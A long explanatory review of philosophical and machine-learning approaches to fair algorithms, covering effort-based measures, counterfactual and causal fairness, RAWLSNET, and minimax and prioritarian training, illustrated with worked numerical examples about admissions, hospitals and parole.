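Recent work has looked for ways around these problems, often by giving up the ranks. Terschuur (2025), in *Locally Robust Policy Learning*, builds on Roemer's theory but never measures effort. He uses machine learning to predict each person's earnings from many circumstances at once, and treats inequality in the *predictions* as inequality of opportunity. A policy's score is

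W = (average earnings) × (1 − G)

where G is the Gini index of the predictions, a measure of inequality that equals 0 when they are all the same. Suppose half the population have backgrounds that predict earnings of $30,000 and the rest have backgrounds that predict $50,000. The average is $40,000 and G is 0.125, so the score is $35,000. A policy that brought both predictions to $36,000 would score higher, although it would make people poorer on average.

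Terschuur applied the method to American survey data to choose which children should attend preschool, based on parental income and the mother's education. Preschool raised adult earnings on average, but lowered them for children with rich and highly educated parents. Penalising inequality of opportunity made no difference, because the rule that maximised average earnings already reduced it sharply. A rule that penalised *all* inequality sent some children to preschool even though attending would lower their earnings. Terschuur notes that the families chose preschool themselves, so his estimates are reliable only if he accounted for other differences between them. He also doubts that assigning places by family background would be enforceable or ethical.

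*Effort-aware Fairness* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct measure of effort. Its opening example is two people with identical CVs, one of whom had to work much harder for it. The paper models effort on Newton's second law, force = mass × acceleration. "Mass" stands for disadvantages outside a person's control, such as childhood poverty, and "acceleration" for how the person's record is improving. Acceleration is calculated from cumulative totals. Someone who earns $60,000, then $90,000, then $100,000 has running totals of $60,000, $150,000 and $250,000. The yearly increases in the total are $90,000 and $100,000, so the acceleration is $10,000. Under this approach, people with equal effort scores should receive similar predictions, whatever their group.

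Nguyen and colleagues showed 149 participants four years of arrests or incomes for pairs of people, then asked how similar the people in each pair were and what risk scores would be fair. Judgements of overall similarity followed trends more closely than totals, with correlations of 0.71 versus 0.50 for arrests and 0.79 versus 0.65 for income. The risk scores that participants considered fair showed the same pattern more weakly. This is good evidence that people care about trends when they judge fairness, but the comparisons did not vary childhood disadvantage, the other half of the formula. The experiment also does not show that trends measure effort. A person's arrests may fall because the police have moved elsewhere, and someone who works hard for the same salary every year has an acceleration of zero.

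A third approach measures how much effort a person still needs to make. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, define effort as the smallest weighted change in an applicant's finances that would turn a refusal into an approval. If one rejected applicant needs another $200 of income and a similar one needs $400, the second needs to make more effort. Fang et al. call such differences between groups *masked inequality*. In mortgage data, rejected women needed larger changes than rejected men even when the models satisfied standard fairness measures. Penalizing this difference during training cut it by more than half and changed the predictions only modestly. A version that allowed for some financial features affecting others cut it by over 90 percent, but with a larger drop in accuracy and a larger rise in expected losses.

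This measure does not require judging how hard anyone has tried. But it does not show whether the difference in burdens is unjust, and it still depends on how the lender weights different changes. Raising one's income by $200 may be easy for a salaried worker who can work overtime and impossible for someone caring for a child.

### Whether the sorting is insulting

Anderson would object to luck egalitarianism even if it could sort people perfectly. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends compensation cheques with letters explaining the reasons. In its letter to the untalented, the board writes that "other people don't value what little you have to offer". She argues that no self-respecting citizen could accept such a message, and that keeping the reasons secret would not help because the policy would still be based on them.

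She argues that luck egalitarianism expresses pity. Someone who pities a sufferer compares the sufferer with themselves and finds the sufferer inferior, whereas compassion is a response to the suffering and stops when it does. A theory that bases people's claims on their inferiority, she argues, cannot also treat them as equals. She also thinks luck egalitarianism is too harsh on people who made bad choices, and that deciding who was responsible requires the state to make intrusive judgements about how people live.

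The political theorist Amy Gutmann suggested to Anderson that luck egalitarians can soften the harshness by holding that nobody deserves certain outcomes, however careless they were. A negligent driver, for example, should still get medical care. Anderson accepts this, but thinks it supports guaranteeing particular goods to everyone, which is closer to her own view. Christiano (1999) replies that luck egalitarians need not accept her description of their position. In a comment for BEARS, an online review service, Arneson concedes that her criticisms "score good points" against several views, including some of his own, and defends a single version that he thinks escapes them. It is a form of *prioritarianism*, which gives more weight to helping people the worse off they are. This weight depends on how badly off a person is in absolute terms, not on how they compare with others, so his version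 addresses the complaint about pity better than the complaint about intrusive judgements.

Roemer's ranking is less open to the charge of insult than the letters suggest. The letters tell people that their talents or looks are defective. A college that ranks Alice among women tells her that five years of education is an achievement given the obstacles women faced, which attributes the defect to society. Bob may feel differently when he learns that his five years count for less because he is a man. Anderson's worry about intrusion applies more directly, because to rank people fairly within types, a college or a bank would have to collect evidence about childhood poverty, family illness and much else. Applicants would also have an incentive to present their lives as full of hardship.

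## Removing the effect of social background with causal models

Roemer proposed ranking applicants within their type, which compares people who had the same start in life but does not trace how that start affected them. Other researchers draw a diagram of how family background leads to schooling, test scores and jobs. A college can then estimate the score an applicant would have had with a richer family and use that estimate in its decision.

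### A small causal graph

A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. A *causal path*, as Carey and Wu (2022) define it in *The Fairness Field Guide*, is a route that follows the arrows from one variable to another. Here is a graph for an imaginary college:

- family income → advanced courses → test score → admission
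- family income → test score

The direct arrow from income to the test score stands for private tutoring. To calculate with the graph, one writes an equation for each variable. These numbers are invented:

courses = 2 + 3 × income + u

score = 50 + 4 × courses + 6 × income + v

Income is 1 for a rich family and 0 for a poor one. The *background variables* u and v stand for everything else that affects courses and scores, such as interest in the subject or a bad night's sleep. The college admits anyone who scores at least 75. Dana, from a poor family, took three advanced courses, scored 66 and was refused. Eli, from a rich family, took five, scored 80 and got in.

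### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave one of the earliest causal definitions of a fair prediction. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. With A for the protected attribute, X for the person's other recorded features and U for the background variables, the condition is

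P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means that one sets the attribute to a′ and recalculates everything it affects. Both sides concern the same person, with the same features x and the same actual attribute a. For Dana, the check has four steps:

1. **Infer the background variables.** The equation gives a poor student two courses, and Dana took three, so u = 1. It gives a poor student with three courses a score of 62, and Dana scored 66, so v = 4.
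2. **Change the attribute.** Set income to 1 and leave u and v alone.
3. **Recompute.** Dana would have taken 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 courses and scored 50 + 24 + 6 + 4 = 84.
4. **Compare.** The college refused Dana at 66 and would have admitted her at 84, so its rule is not counterfactually fair.

The same steps give Eli u = 0 and v = 4, and a score of 62 had his family been poor.

Kusner and colleagues show that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. The college could rank applicants by 4u + v, which is 8 for Dana and 4 for Eli. In this example, that is equivalent to adding 18 points to every poor applicant's score, 12 for the missing courses and 6 for the missing tutoring. If u and v are distributed the same way in both groups, the rule admits the same share of each, as ranking within types would. It also shares the weakness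 of ranking within types, because if Dana had a fever on the day of the test, the fever is part of v and counts against her.

The method requires the college to know each applicant's family income, because leaving out an attribute can make a prediction less fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars, although they drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that looks only at the car will overcharge them. The insurer can correct for this if it also knows each driver's race, by subtracting the part of the preference that race explains.

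They tried their method on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They believed that race and sex had affected all three, so they could not use any of the recorded scores directly. One version of the model used the scores to infer a hidden variable called "knowledge". Another predicted the scores from race and sex and kept only the differences between the actual and predicted scores, which are much like u and v.

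| Model | Typical error in predicted grades |
|---|---|
| Uses everything, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Leaves out race and sex | 0.894 |
| Uses the leftover parts of the scores | 0.918 |
| Uses inferred "knowledge" | 0.929 |

The fair models were slightly less accurate, but accuracy here meant matching grades that the researchers considered biased. The experiment could not show that the graph was right, because the researchers used the same assumed graph to generate the counterfactual students and to judge which models were fair. They defend this as normal practice for testing a new causal method.

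Kusner and colleagues also argue that their definition makes irrelevant the conflict that unequal base rates create between equal true positive rates and predictive parity for both possible predictions. If the protected attribute caused the difference in base rates, they would predict only the part of the recorded outcome that the attribute did not cause, which is equally common in every group. A lender would still see more defaults in one group, but would no longer treat the difference as a reason to refuse loans.

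### Deciding which paths are fair

Some effects of background may be acceptable. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44 percent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 percent of the women. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. Kusner and colleagues consider the gap acceptable if one regards the choice of department as the applicant's own. They therefore offer a *path-specific* version of their definition, which keeps variables on acceptable paths at their actual values and recalculates only the effects along unfair ones.

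If the imaginary college regarded advanced courses as a choice and only tutoring as an unfair advantage, it would leave Dana's courses at three and add the 6 points for tutoring.

| What the college corrects for | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 80 |
| Tutoring | 72 | 80 |
| Tutoring and courses | 84 | 80 |

The causal graph shows how many points came through each path, which ranking within types cannot do. But Dana's place depends on whether the college holds her responsible for how many advanced courses she took, which is the old question of what counts as effort and what counts as circumstance. If her school offered only three, treating that number as her choice would be a mistake, and the graph would not reveal it.

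### RAWLSNET

Arif Khan and colleagues objected that scoring adults with a model comes too late to deliver Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. In *RAWLSNET*, Liu, Shafi and colleagues (2021) try to meet the principle by changing an earlier decision. For example, a college might admit more poor students so that employers can later hire on qualifications alone without favouring the rich.

Their system works on a *Bayesian network*, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. The user supplies a network, or data from which the system can learn one, and then identifies:

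- the variables that justify unequal results, such as talent
- the sensitive variables, such as family background
- the decision that the user can change, such as admission
- the social position at stake, such as a good job

RAWLSNET then looks for new probabilities for the changeable decision that satisfy

P(job | talent, background) = P(job | talent)

at every level of talent and for every background. This gives a set of linear equations. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 60 percent of talented people from rich families get good jobs. Among talented people from poor families, 70 percent of those who attend the college get good jobs, and 30 percent of those who do not. If the college admits a share c of them, their overall rate is 0.3 + 0.4c, which reaches 0.6 when c is 0.75. If only 50 percent of the poor graduates got good jobs, even admitting every talented poor applicant would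 not be enough. In such cases, or when the college has a limited number of places, RAWLSNET finds the closest result it can.

The output is the same network with new probabilities for that one decision. Liu and colleagues suggest using this network to inform policy or to generate "aspirational data" from an imaginary fair society. If an algorithm trained on such data still treats groups unfairly, biased data cannot be the only cause.

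They tested the system on two invented examples, a synthetic personnel dataset from IBM and real records of students in India. In the Indian data, they used an early school test as a stand-in for talent and let the system change who got internships. These are the chances of a good salary before and after:

| School test | Men before | Women before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 50.9% | 30.6% | 43.1% |
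| High score | 61.9% | 33.9% | 47.8% |

Women gained and men lost. In the IBM data, however, the chance of a recent promotion fell for both sexes at four of the five levels of education. Among people with doctorates, for example, it went from 40.2 percent for men and 36.5 percent for women to 34.8 percent for both. This can happen because the equation requires the chances to be equal but doesn't set how high they should be.

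One of the invented examples, about political campaigns, had no exact solution because seven of the eight funding probabilities would have to exceed 1. All four tests were calculations inside a model, and none changed a real admissions or internship policy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that talent is not directly observable and that home life affects even early test scores. If poverty has lowered a child's score, RAWLSNET will underestimate the child's talent and match the child's chances to those of less talented children.

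### When the graph is wrong

These methods are only as reliable as the causal graph they assume. Kusner and colleagues accept that counterfactual assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable", because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. The direction of the arrows can also be uncertain. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three variables, A, B and C, where A and C are unrelated once B is known. A may affect B, which affects C; C may affect B, which affects A; or B may affect both. Data on the three variables cannot distinguish these possibilities. With ten variables, there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs.

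Knowing what happened first rules out many of them, since a test at eighteen cannot affect a family's income ten years earlier. Causes that nobody recorded are harder to deal with. Suppose the 6 points that the college attributes to tutoring really come from having parents who went to university. If all the rich parents in its records went and none of the poor ones did, both explanations fit the records equally well. Under the second, a richer family would have given Dana three more courses but not the extra 6 points. Her score would have been 78, and Eli, at 80, would deserve the place. Kusner and colleagues would probably add parents' education to the protected attributes, since they think the causes of a protected attribute should usually be protected too. This would put Dana ahead again, but the college can only add causes it has thought of.

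Early methods generally gave one answer from one assumed graph, while much of the work from 2025 and 2026 gives a range of answers. Valério and colleagues resample the data many times, use an algorithm to find graphs that fit each sample, and repeat the fairness check with every graph. In a test with synthetic data, specifying that the protected attribute came before the other variables cut the average variance in one classifier's counterfactual scores from 0.0126 to 0.0006. Forbidding any arrow from the attribute to one of the features cut it further, to 0.0001, and also made the classifier look fairer. A narrow range shows that the graphs give similar results, but this may be because they share a mistaken assumption.

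Even the correct graph may not give a single value for the size of an effect. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates upper and lower bounds on three kinds of effect. A *direct* effect of race on a risk score goes through no other recorded variable, and an *indirect* effect goes through something race affects, such as a criminal record. A *spurious* effect comes from a common cause of race and the score, such as birthplace, which segregation has linked to race. The paper applies the method to COMPAS and finds a spurious effect that raised the scores of Black defendants. Counterfactual fairness would leave this effect in place, because changing a person's race in the model does not change where they were born. Kusner and colleagues had expected demographic attributes to have no such common causes.

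*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) reduces the knowledge needed by grouping variables into clusters and learning only how the clusters affect one another. It aims for *interventional fairness*, which compares the average prediction across a population when everyone's attribute is set to one value and then to another. This guarantee is weaker because, as Kusner and colleagues had pointed out, the two averages can match even if a model strongly favours half the people and strongly disfavours the other half.

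### Whether one can change only a person's race or sex

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that no causal graph of the usual kind can correctly represent sex or race. Such graphs assume *modularity*, which means that one part of the system can change while the rest keeps working as before. This assumption makes sense only if the variables are separate things.

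They compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Mass and believing in the Resurrection are *constitutive* of Catholicism, meaning that they are part of what it is. One could draw arrows from "Catholic" to these practices and beliefs, and then ask what effect being Catholic would have if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead. But changing the practices and beliefs for everybody would change the religion.

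In causal graphs of the Berkeley case, researchers usually draw an arrow from sex to choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that "math is a male-y thing". People steer boys towards mathematics and expect men to be good at it, and this is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. Sex would mean something else in a world where both sexes applied equally to every department, so it is unclear what we could learn about discrimination in our world from admissions in that one. They also argue that sex discrimination is worse than a dislike of attached earlobes because society attaches far more meaning to sex, so a graph that separates sex from its social meaning leaves out the reason for concern.

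This is a minor problem for the example of Dana, because a grant could raise one family's income without changing what money is. It is more serious for social class, if class consists partly of schooling and occupation, and for race. If race consists partly of neighbourhood, schooling and other people's expectations, "the same person of another race" has no clear meaning until someone specifies which of these to change. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related point that users of counterfactual fairness must first choose which imaginary worlds to consider.

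Kusner and colleagues had already suggested treating a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each possible even if all of them together are not. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2023) develops a different defence. He starts from an experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar CVs under stereotypically Black or white names. CVs with white names received 50 percent more callbacks. Changing this *signal* of race, without changing anyone's race, was enough to show that employers responded to race.

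Weinberger is responding to *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2018), which imagines a society where Royals wear purple capes and other people step off the pavement for them. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss that people defer to the rank. Weinberger agrees, but notes that lending a commoner a cape is still a good way to find out whether people treat the ranks differently. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Authenticity is more than a label, even though its value is a social convention and one can test its effect on price only by changing what buyers are told.

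He also concedes that this approach stops working when there is no end to the signals a fair test would have to change, because the causal question then no longer has a clear meaning. After the first Clinton–Trump debate in 2016, for example, academics restaged it with the sexes reversed, and many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton", who smiled too much. A fair test would have to change the smile as well, and every other gesture that people read differently in men and women.

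Because of that concession, Weinberger's defence supports experiments on discrimination better than it supports counterfactual fairness. Swapping the name on a CV tests how an employer treats a finished CV, which is a question about formal fairness. Kusner and colleagues want to recalculate the CV itself, including the schooling and grades that the applicant would have had. That depends on how someone would have fared after a whole life as a person of another race, a question Weinberger explicitly sets aside.

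The two sides have since moved closer. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) argues that researchers can test for discrimination, provided they state and defend a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to write such a theory down. If a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, one can say it did so because the object was crimson or because it was red. Both are true at different levels of detail, and the object cannot stop being red while staying crimson. The paper treats race in the same way, as a summary of more detailed features such as appearance, ancestry and social position. Changing a person's race in the model then means changing some of those features, and the researcher has to list which ones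 count.

This answers the complaint about modularity, because race and the features that make it up no longer appear as separate causes in one graph. It works neatly only if different ways of changing the features have roughly the same effect, as different shades of red do for the bird. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that changing only the name on a CV may fail this condition, and that different lists of features can lead to different verdicts. A researcher might test for direct discrimination by a lender that refuses people because of their postcode. If she counts neighbourhood as part of race, she will change it along with the name and find racial discrimination. If she does not, she will hold it fixed and may find none.

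## Training models to protect the worst-off

The causal methods would give Dana the score she might have had with a richer family. A college could instead ask how its model treats the people who do worst under it, whatever the reason. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness means giving everyone an equal chance of some benefit or minimising harm to the least advantaged. The second idea goes back to Rawls's difference principle and is simple enough to write into a training objective.

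### The difference principle and prioritarianism

The difference principle allows inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged. Higher pay for inventors might meet this condition if it led to inventions that improve the lives of the poor. As Buijsman (2023) explains in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Rawls's theory puts equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and then the difference principle. A government therefore may not raise the incomes of the poor by taking away anyone's vote.

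"Benefit" also needs a baseline. Otsuka (2025) points out in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls compares people's shares with an equal division rather than with what they have now. In an unjust society, using current shares as the baseline would protect whatever the rich had already acquired.

Prioritarianism, which Arneson defended in his reply to Anderson, is more flexible. It gives extra weight to gains for the worse-off, but a large gain for someone comfortable can still outweigh a tiny gain for someone poor. Utilitarianism gives equal gains equal weight, whoever receives them. None of the three theories implies that a gap between people is bad in itself.

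### Three models and levelling down

Suppose a hospital has to choose one of three models to diagnose 10,000 patients, 8,000 from Group A and 2,000 from Group B. Every wrong diagnosis does the same harm.

| Model | Error in Group A | Error in Group B | Average error | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 20% | 8% | 800 |
| Second | 10% | 14% | 10.8% | 1,080 |
| Third | 15% | 15% | 15% | 1,500 |

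Ordinary training minimises average error, so it selects the first model. *Minimax training* minimises the error of the group with the highest error, so it selects the second. A rule requiring equal error rates selects the third.

Replacing the first model with the second prevents 120 wrong diagnoses in Group B but adds 400 in Group A. A utilitarian would object to that exchange, and there is real moral disagreement about whether it is worth making. Replacing the second model with the third adds 400 wrong diagnoses in Group A and 20 in Group B. This is *levelling down*, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone.

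Rawls judges inequalities against a baseline of equality, which here is the third model. The second model makes fewer errors than the third in both groups. Group A gains more, but no available model does better for Group B, so the difference principle permits the inequality. If the hospital already used the first model and allowed only changes that helped everyone, it could never adopt the second.

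Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) show in *Minimax Group Fairness* that the result is general. If a model has equal error rates, every group's rate is the worst group's rate, and a minimax model's worst rate is by definition no higher. Every group therefore does at least as well under the minimax model. One way to build the best equal-error model is to find the minimax model and then deliberately add mistakes for the groups with lower error rates. Their example is a model that predicts which children are at risk of harm. Most of the children it covers are disadvantaged, so adding mistakes for one group does not redistribute anything from rich to poor.

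Equality does not always involve levelling down. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) proves that a model with equal losses across groups is also a minimax model if no other model lowers every group's loss. A developer can therefore check for levelling down by looking for an alternative that would help every group.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), argue that developers rarely make such checks. Many methods reward a smaller gap between groups however it comes about, and researchers often report the gap without reporting which groups became worse off. The paper proposes *levelling up*, which sets a minimum standard of performance for every group. If the hospital capped every group's error at 14 percent, it would rule out the first and third models.

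People sometimes accept a burden on everyone in return for equal treatment, as when airports search every bag, and a defender of strict equality can cite this in reply. But travellers value the uniform procedure, whereas patients do not see one another's error rates. It is hard to imagine Group B asking for 20 more wrong diagnoses among its own members so that Group A could have 400 more.

### Between the average and the worst case

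A designer does not have to choose between ignoring the worst-off and giving them absolute priority. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, describes a family of formulas called *power means*. For groups with population shares w and error rates e, the formula is

M_p = (w₁e₁^p + w₂e₂^p + …)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the average error. Raising p puts more weight on the higher error rates, and as p goes to infinity, M_p becomes the worst group's error. For benefits instead of errors, p runs from 1 down to minus infinity. The values in between are prioritarian. Here are the hospital's three models, where lower is better:

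| p | First | Second | Third | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 10.8 | 15.0 | First |
| 2 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 15.0 | First |
| 3 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 15.0 | Second |
| infinity | 20.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 | Second |

The preferred model changes at a p of about 2.5. The third model is never the best choice, whatever the value of p, because the second makes fewer errors in both groups. The hospital cannot determine which p to use from the patient data, since p expresses how much extra harm to Group A the hospital would accept to spare Group B.

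Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, applies a similar sliding scale to individuals:

L = (1/λ) × log(average of e^(λ × loss))

A λ near zero gives the average loss, and a very large λ gives the loss of the single worst-off person. Rigobon trained models on five datasets at many values of λ. In the COMPAS data, a larger λ lowered the worst individual loss and raised the average. It also narrowed the gap between racial groups, but only by levelling down, as the average group loss and the worst group loss both rose. In data on credit card defaults, changing λ made almost no difference.

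Some of this trade-off came from using too simple a model. Rigobon found that on the COMPAS data, deeper neural networks could achieve a substantially lower worst individual loss than logistic regression at the same average loss. A developer should try a better model before sacrificing one person's accuracy for another's.

The worst case is also a crude measure because it ignores everyone else. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) compares two search engines, each with three users. The users' scores are 1, 0.9 and 0.1 with the first engine and 1, 0.8 and 0.1 with the second. The minimum is 0.1 for both, although the first engine is better for one user and worse for nobody. *Leximin* breaks the tie by comparing the worst-off users, then the second worst-off if those are equal, and so on. Such ties are common in practice because nearly every search engine fails completely on some query. In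 one 2021 competition, 83 percent of the entries tied on their worst score. Ranking by leximin instead of the average also changed the order a great deal in Diaz's comparisons, with one system falling from 6th place to 36th and another rising from 31st to 9th.

According to Tungodden and Vallentyne's *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), Rawls did not mean the difference principle as leximin, though philosophers often read it that way. On their account, his least advantaged are a group that includes more than the very worst-off individuals, and he gives priority to that group's total or average benefit. This reading supports measuring average error within groups. Rigobon thinks giving priority to the worst-off individuals is closer to Rawls's veil of ignorance, because the group reading assumes that people already know how features and outcomes are distributed within each group. Both readings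 have some basis in Rawls, but only the group reading keeps a single unlucky case from determining policy for thousands of people.

### Minimax training as a repeated game

Real developers do not have three finished models to compare. They have to search through a huge number of possible ones. Martinez and colleagues proposed minimax fairness for classification in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020), with an algorithm that alternates between training a model and adjusting the weight on each group. Diana and colleagues developed a version that provably converges. It is a game between two parts of a program, a *learner* that chooses models and a *regulator* that chooses weights:

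1. The regulator gives each group a weight equal to its share of the population.
2. The learner trains the model with the lowest weighted error.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × the group's error), where η sets the size of the step. The weights of badly served groups grow fastest.
4. The two repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The final system picks at random among all the models the learner has trained.

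In the hospital example, the weights start at 0.8 and 0.2, and the learner picks the first model. With η at 1, each round with that model multiplies Group B's weight by e^0.20 and Group A's by only e^0.05. The learner switches to the second model when Group B's weight exceeds five-sixths of Group A's, which happens in the tenth round. Group B still has a higher error rate under the second model, so its weight keeps growing and the learner never switches back. After 90 rounds, the final system uses the first model a tenth of the time, and Group B's error is 14.6 percent, which approaches 14 percent with more rounds.

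For K groups and a suitable step size, ln K/(2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the worst group's error within ε of the best possible value. That is about 3,500 rounds for two groups and a margin of one percentage point. The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error in every round. It can do this in linear regression but not in most yes-or-no classification, where Diana and colleagues rely on approximations. The guarantee also covers only the training data. How well it carries over to new people depends mainly on the size of the smallest group, so it is weakest for the small minorities that most need it.

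The method has two practical advantages. Groups can overlap, so a developer can protect Black people, women and Black women at the same time. And although training requires group labels, the finished model does not need them, which matters where the law forbids lenders or insurers to use them. But the final system chooses among models at random, so two patients with identical records may get different diagnoses, which would violate formal fairness.

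A relaxed version sets a cap on every group's error and then minimises the average. If the hospital set the cap at 17 percent, it could use the first model half the time and the second model the other half. The error rates would be 7.5 percent in Group A and 17 percent in Group B, and the average would be 9.4 percent. In some cases, a slightly looser cap greatly reduces the average error.

A developer who counts only false positives can easily minimise the worst group's error rate with a model that never flags anyone. Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*, avoid this by dividing people by true outcome as well as group, so that their "Rawls classifier" minimises the largest false positive or false negative rate in any group. They prove that, except in trivial cases, at least two sets of people share the worst rate, one with the outcome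 and one without it. Their method can also adapt an existing model without retraining it. In their tests, which included a model that detects toxic text, the worst error rates were lower with this adaptation than with leading group-fairness methods.

Developers often lack group labels. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto and colleagues train models without them by minimising the loss under the least favourable reweighting of the data, within limits. A simplified version minimises the average loss of the worst-served 20 percent of individuals. If every group makes up at least 20 percent of users, no group's average loss can exceed that figure, so reducing it lowers the maximum possible loss for every group, even when the groups are unknown. Hashimoto and colleagues also wanted to stop disparities from growing over time, as they can when badly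 served users leave and the next model has less data about people like them.

However, the worst-served 20 percent may include many people whose records are wrong. Rigobon notes that a designer who cares about the worst case cannot discard outliers as noise. If a clerk has recorded a healthy patient as ill, training will give the most weight to reproducing the clerk's mistake.

### From error rates to welfare

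All these methods treat an error as a harm, but different errors do different amounts of harm. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, treats the successes and errors of a model as something to distribute, and asks how different moral theories would distribute them. The main example is a parole decision, with invented utilities:

| Decision and outcome | Prisoner | Public | Total |
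|---|---|---|---|
| Detain someone who would reoffend | −100 | 400 | 300 |
| Detain someone who would not | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Release someone who reoffends | 100 | −400 | −300 |
| Release someone who does not | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A utilitarian chooses the model with the highest total. A "prioritarian", as Leben uses the term, chooses the one whose lowest value is highest. Leben also suggests giving extra weight to some outcomes, because detaining a peaceful black prisoner may harm society more than detaining a peaceful white one by prolonging a history of deprivation. In the example, 70 percent of black prisoners and 48 percent of white prisoners reoffend. Leben uses the ratio of these rates, about 1.4, to increase both the harm of wrongly detaining black prisoners and the benefit of rightly releasing them.

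With the utilities in the table, detention has the higher expected utility when a prisoner's risk of reoffending exceeds 33 percent. With the extra weights, the threshold for black prisoners rises to 41 percent. Weighting outcomes by race therefore means applying different standards by race, and its advocates need to defend doing so.

The group averages in this example also depend on whose welfare is counted. Leben's sample model detains half of the 600 white prisoners and half of the 200 black prisoners. If only the prisoners' own utility is counted, the average is −5 in both groups, so neither is worse off. If the public's utility is included, the average is 162 for decisions about white prisoners and 75 for decisions about black prisoners, mainly because the model releases more black prisoners who reoffend. But the victims bear the harm from reoffending, so the lower figure does not mean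 that black prisoners are worse off.

Leben advises companies to choose a principle and be ready to defend it, but does not claim that any one theory is correct. Leben's later book, *AI Fairness* (2025), develops a theory of algorithmic justice inspired by Rawls.

For decisions about access to jobs and education, Buijsman puts fair equality of opportunity first and recommends measures close to demographic parity. For most other decisions, he applies the difference principle. He advises developers to identify the type of error that most affects people's welfare, focus on the corresponding fairness measure, and accept a loss of accuracy only if the worst-off end up better off in absolute terms. In lending, he thinks the worst error is granting a loan that the borrower cannot repay. In cancer diagnosis, it is probably missing a case, provided doctors confirm the diagnosis before starting treatment.

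He tests the idea on a mortgage study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2022), who compared an ordinary model with one trained to be fairer to Black applicants.

| | Ordinary model | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 17.4% | 1.46% |
| Black applicants approved | 4,722 | 12,494 |
| Their average loan | $258,280 | $163,820 |

Black applicants borrow much more in total under the fairer model, even though their average loan is smaller. Multiplying the last two rows gives a rise from about $1.22 billion to $2.05 billion. (Buijsman puts the increase at $1,273 million, but these figures imply about $827 million.) However, the overall false positive rate rose by 362 percent. Buijsman suspects that more than half of the Black borrowers may have received loans they could not afford, although the study did not report the number. If so, the fairer model could leave Black applicants as a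 group poorer. Under the difference principle, the choice between the models depends on how many of these borrowers received loans they could not afford, which cannot be determined from the approval gap or the total amount of lending.

Buijsman accepts that developers will rarely know such long-term effects, and suggests that they start by measuring the good that the model distributes, such as loans or health. This measure can mislead, since his own example shows that receiving more loans can make people worse off. He also requires that the bank remain solvent, because a bankrupt lender cannot help anyone.

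### Whether Rawls's principle applies to a model

Arif Khan and colleagues objected to applying Rawls's principle of fair opportunity to a single decision, because Rawls was writing about the basic structure of society. The same objection applies to his difference principle, and an essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) uses it to argue that algorithms may never be fair.

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, replies that the basic structure consists of systems that combine people and technology, so principles of justice apply to AI when it shapes how those systems work. This argument is convincing for a risk tool that courts use to decide who goes to jail, but less so for an app that recommends films. Buijsman replies more broadly that a society cannot live up to Rawls's principles if only its government follows them, so companies should also consider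 the worst-off. Rawls's followers already disagree about how widely the principles apply. Freeman (2024), in *A Response*, discusses the view that they should govern property, contract and tort law, and has defended a similar view.

Even so, Rawls defended maximising the minimum for a choice that people make once, with little knowledge and at the risk of a terrible outcome, not as a rule for all choices. A developer, by contrast, can measure error rates and retrain a bad model. Minimax training for an ordinary product therefore needs a separate justification, such as the seriousness of the harm to the people the product serves worst.

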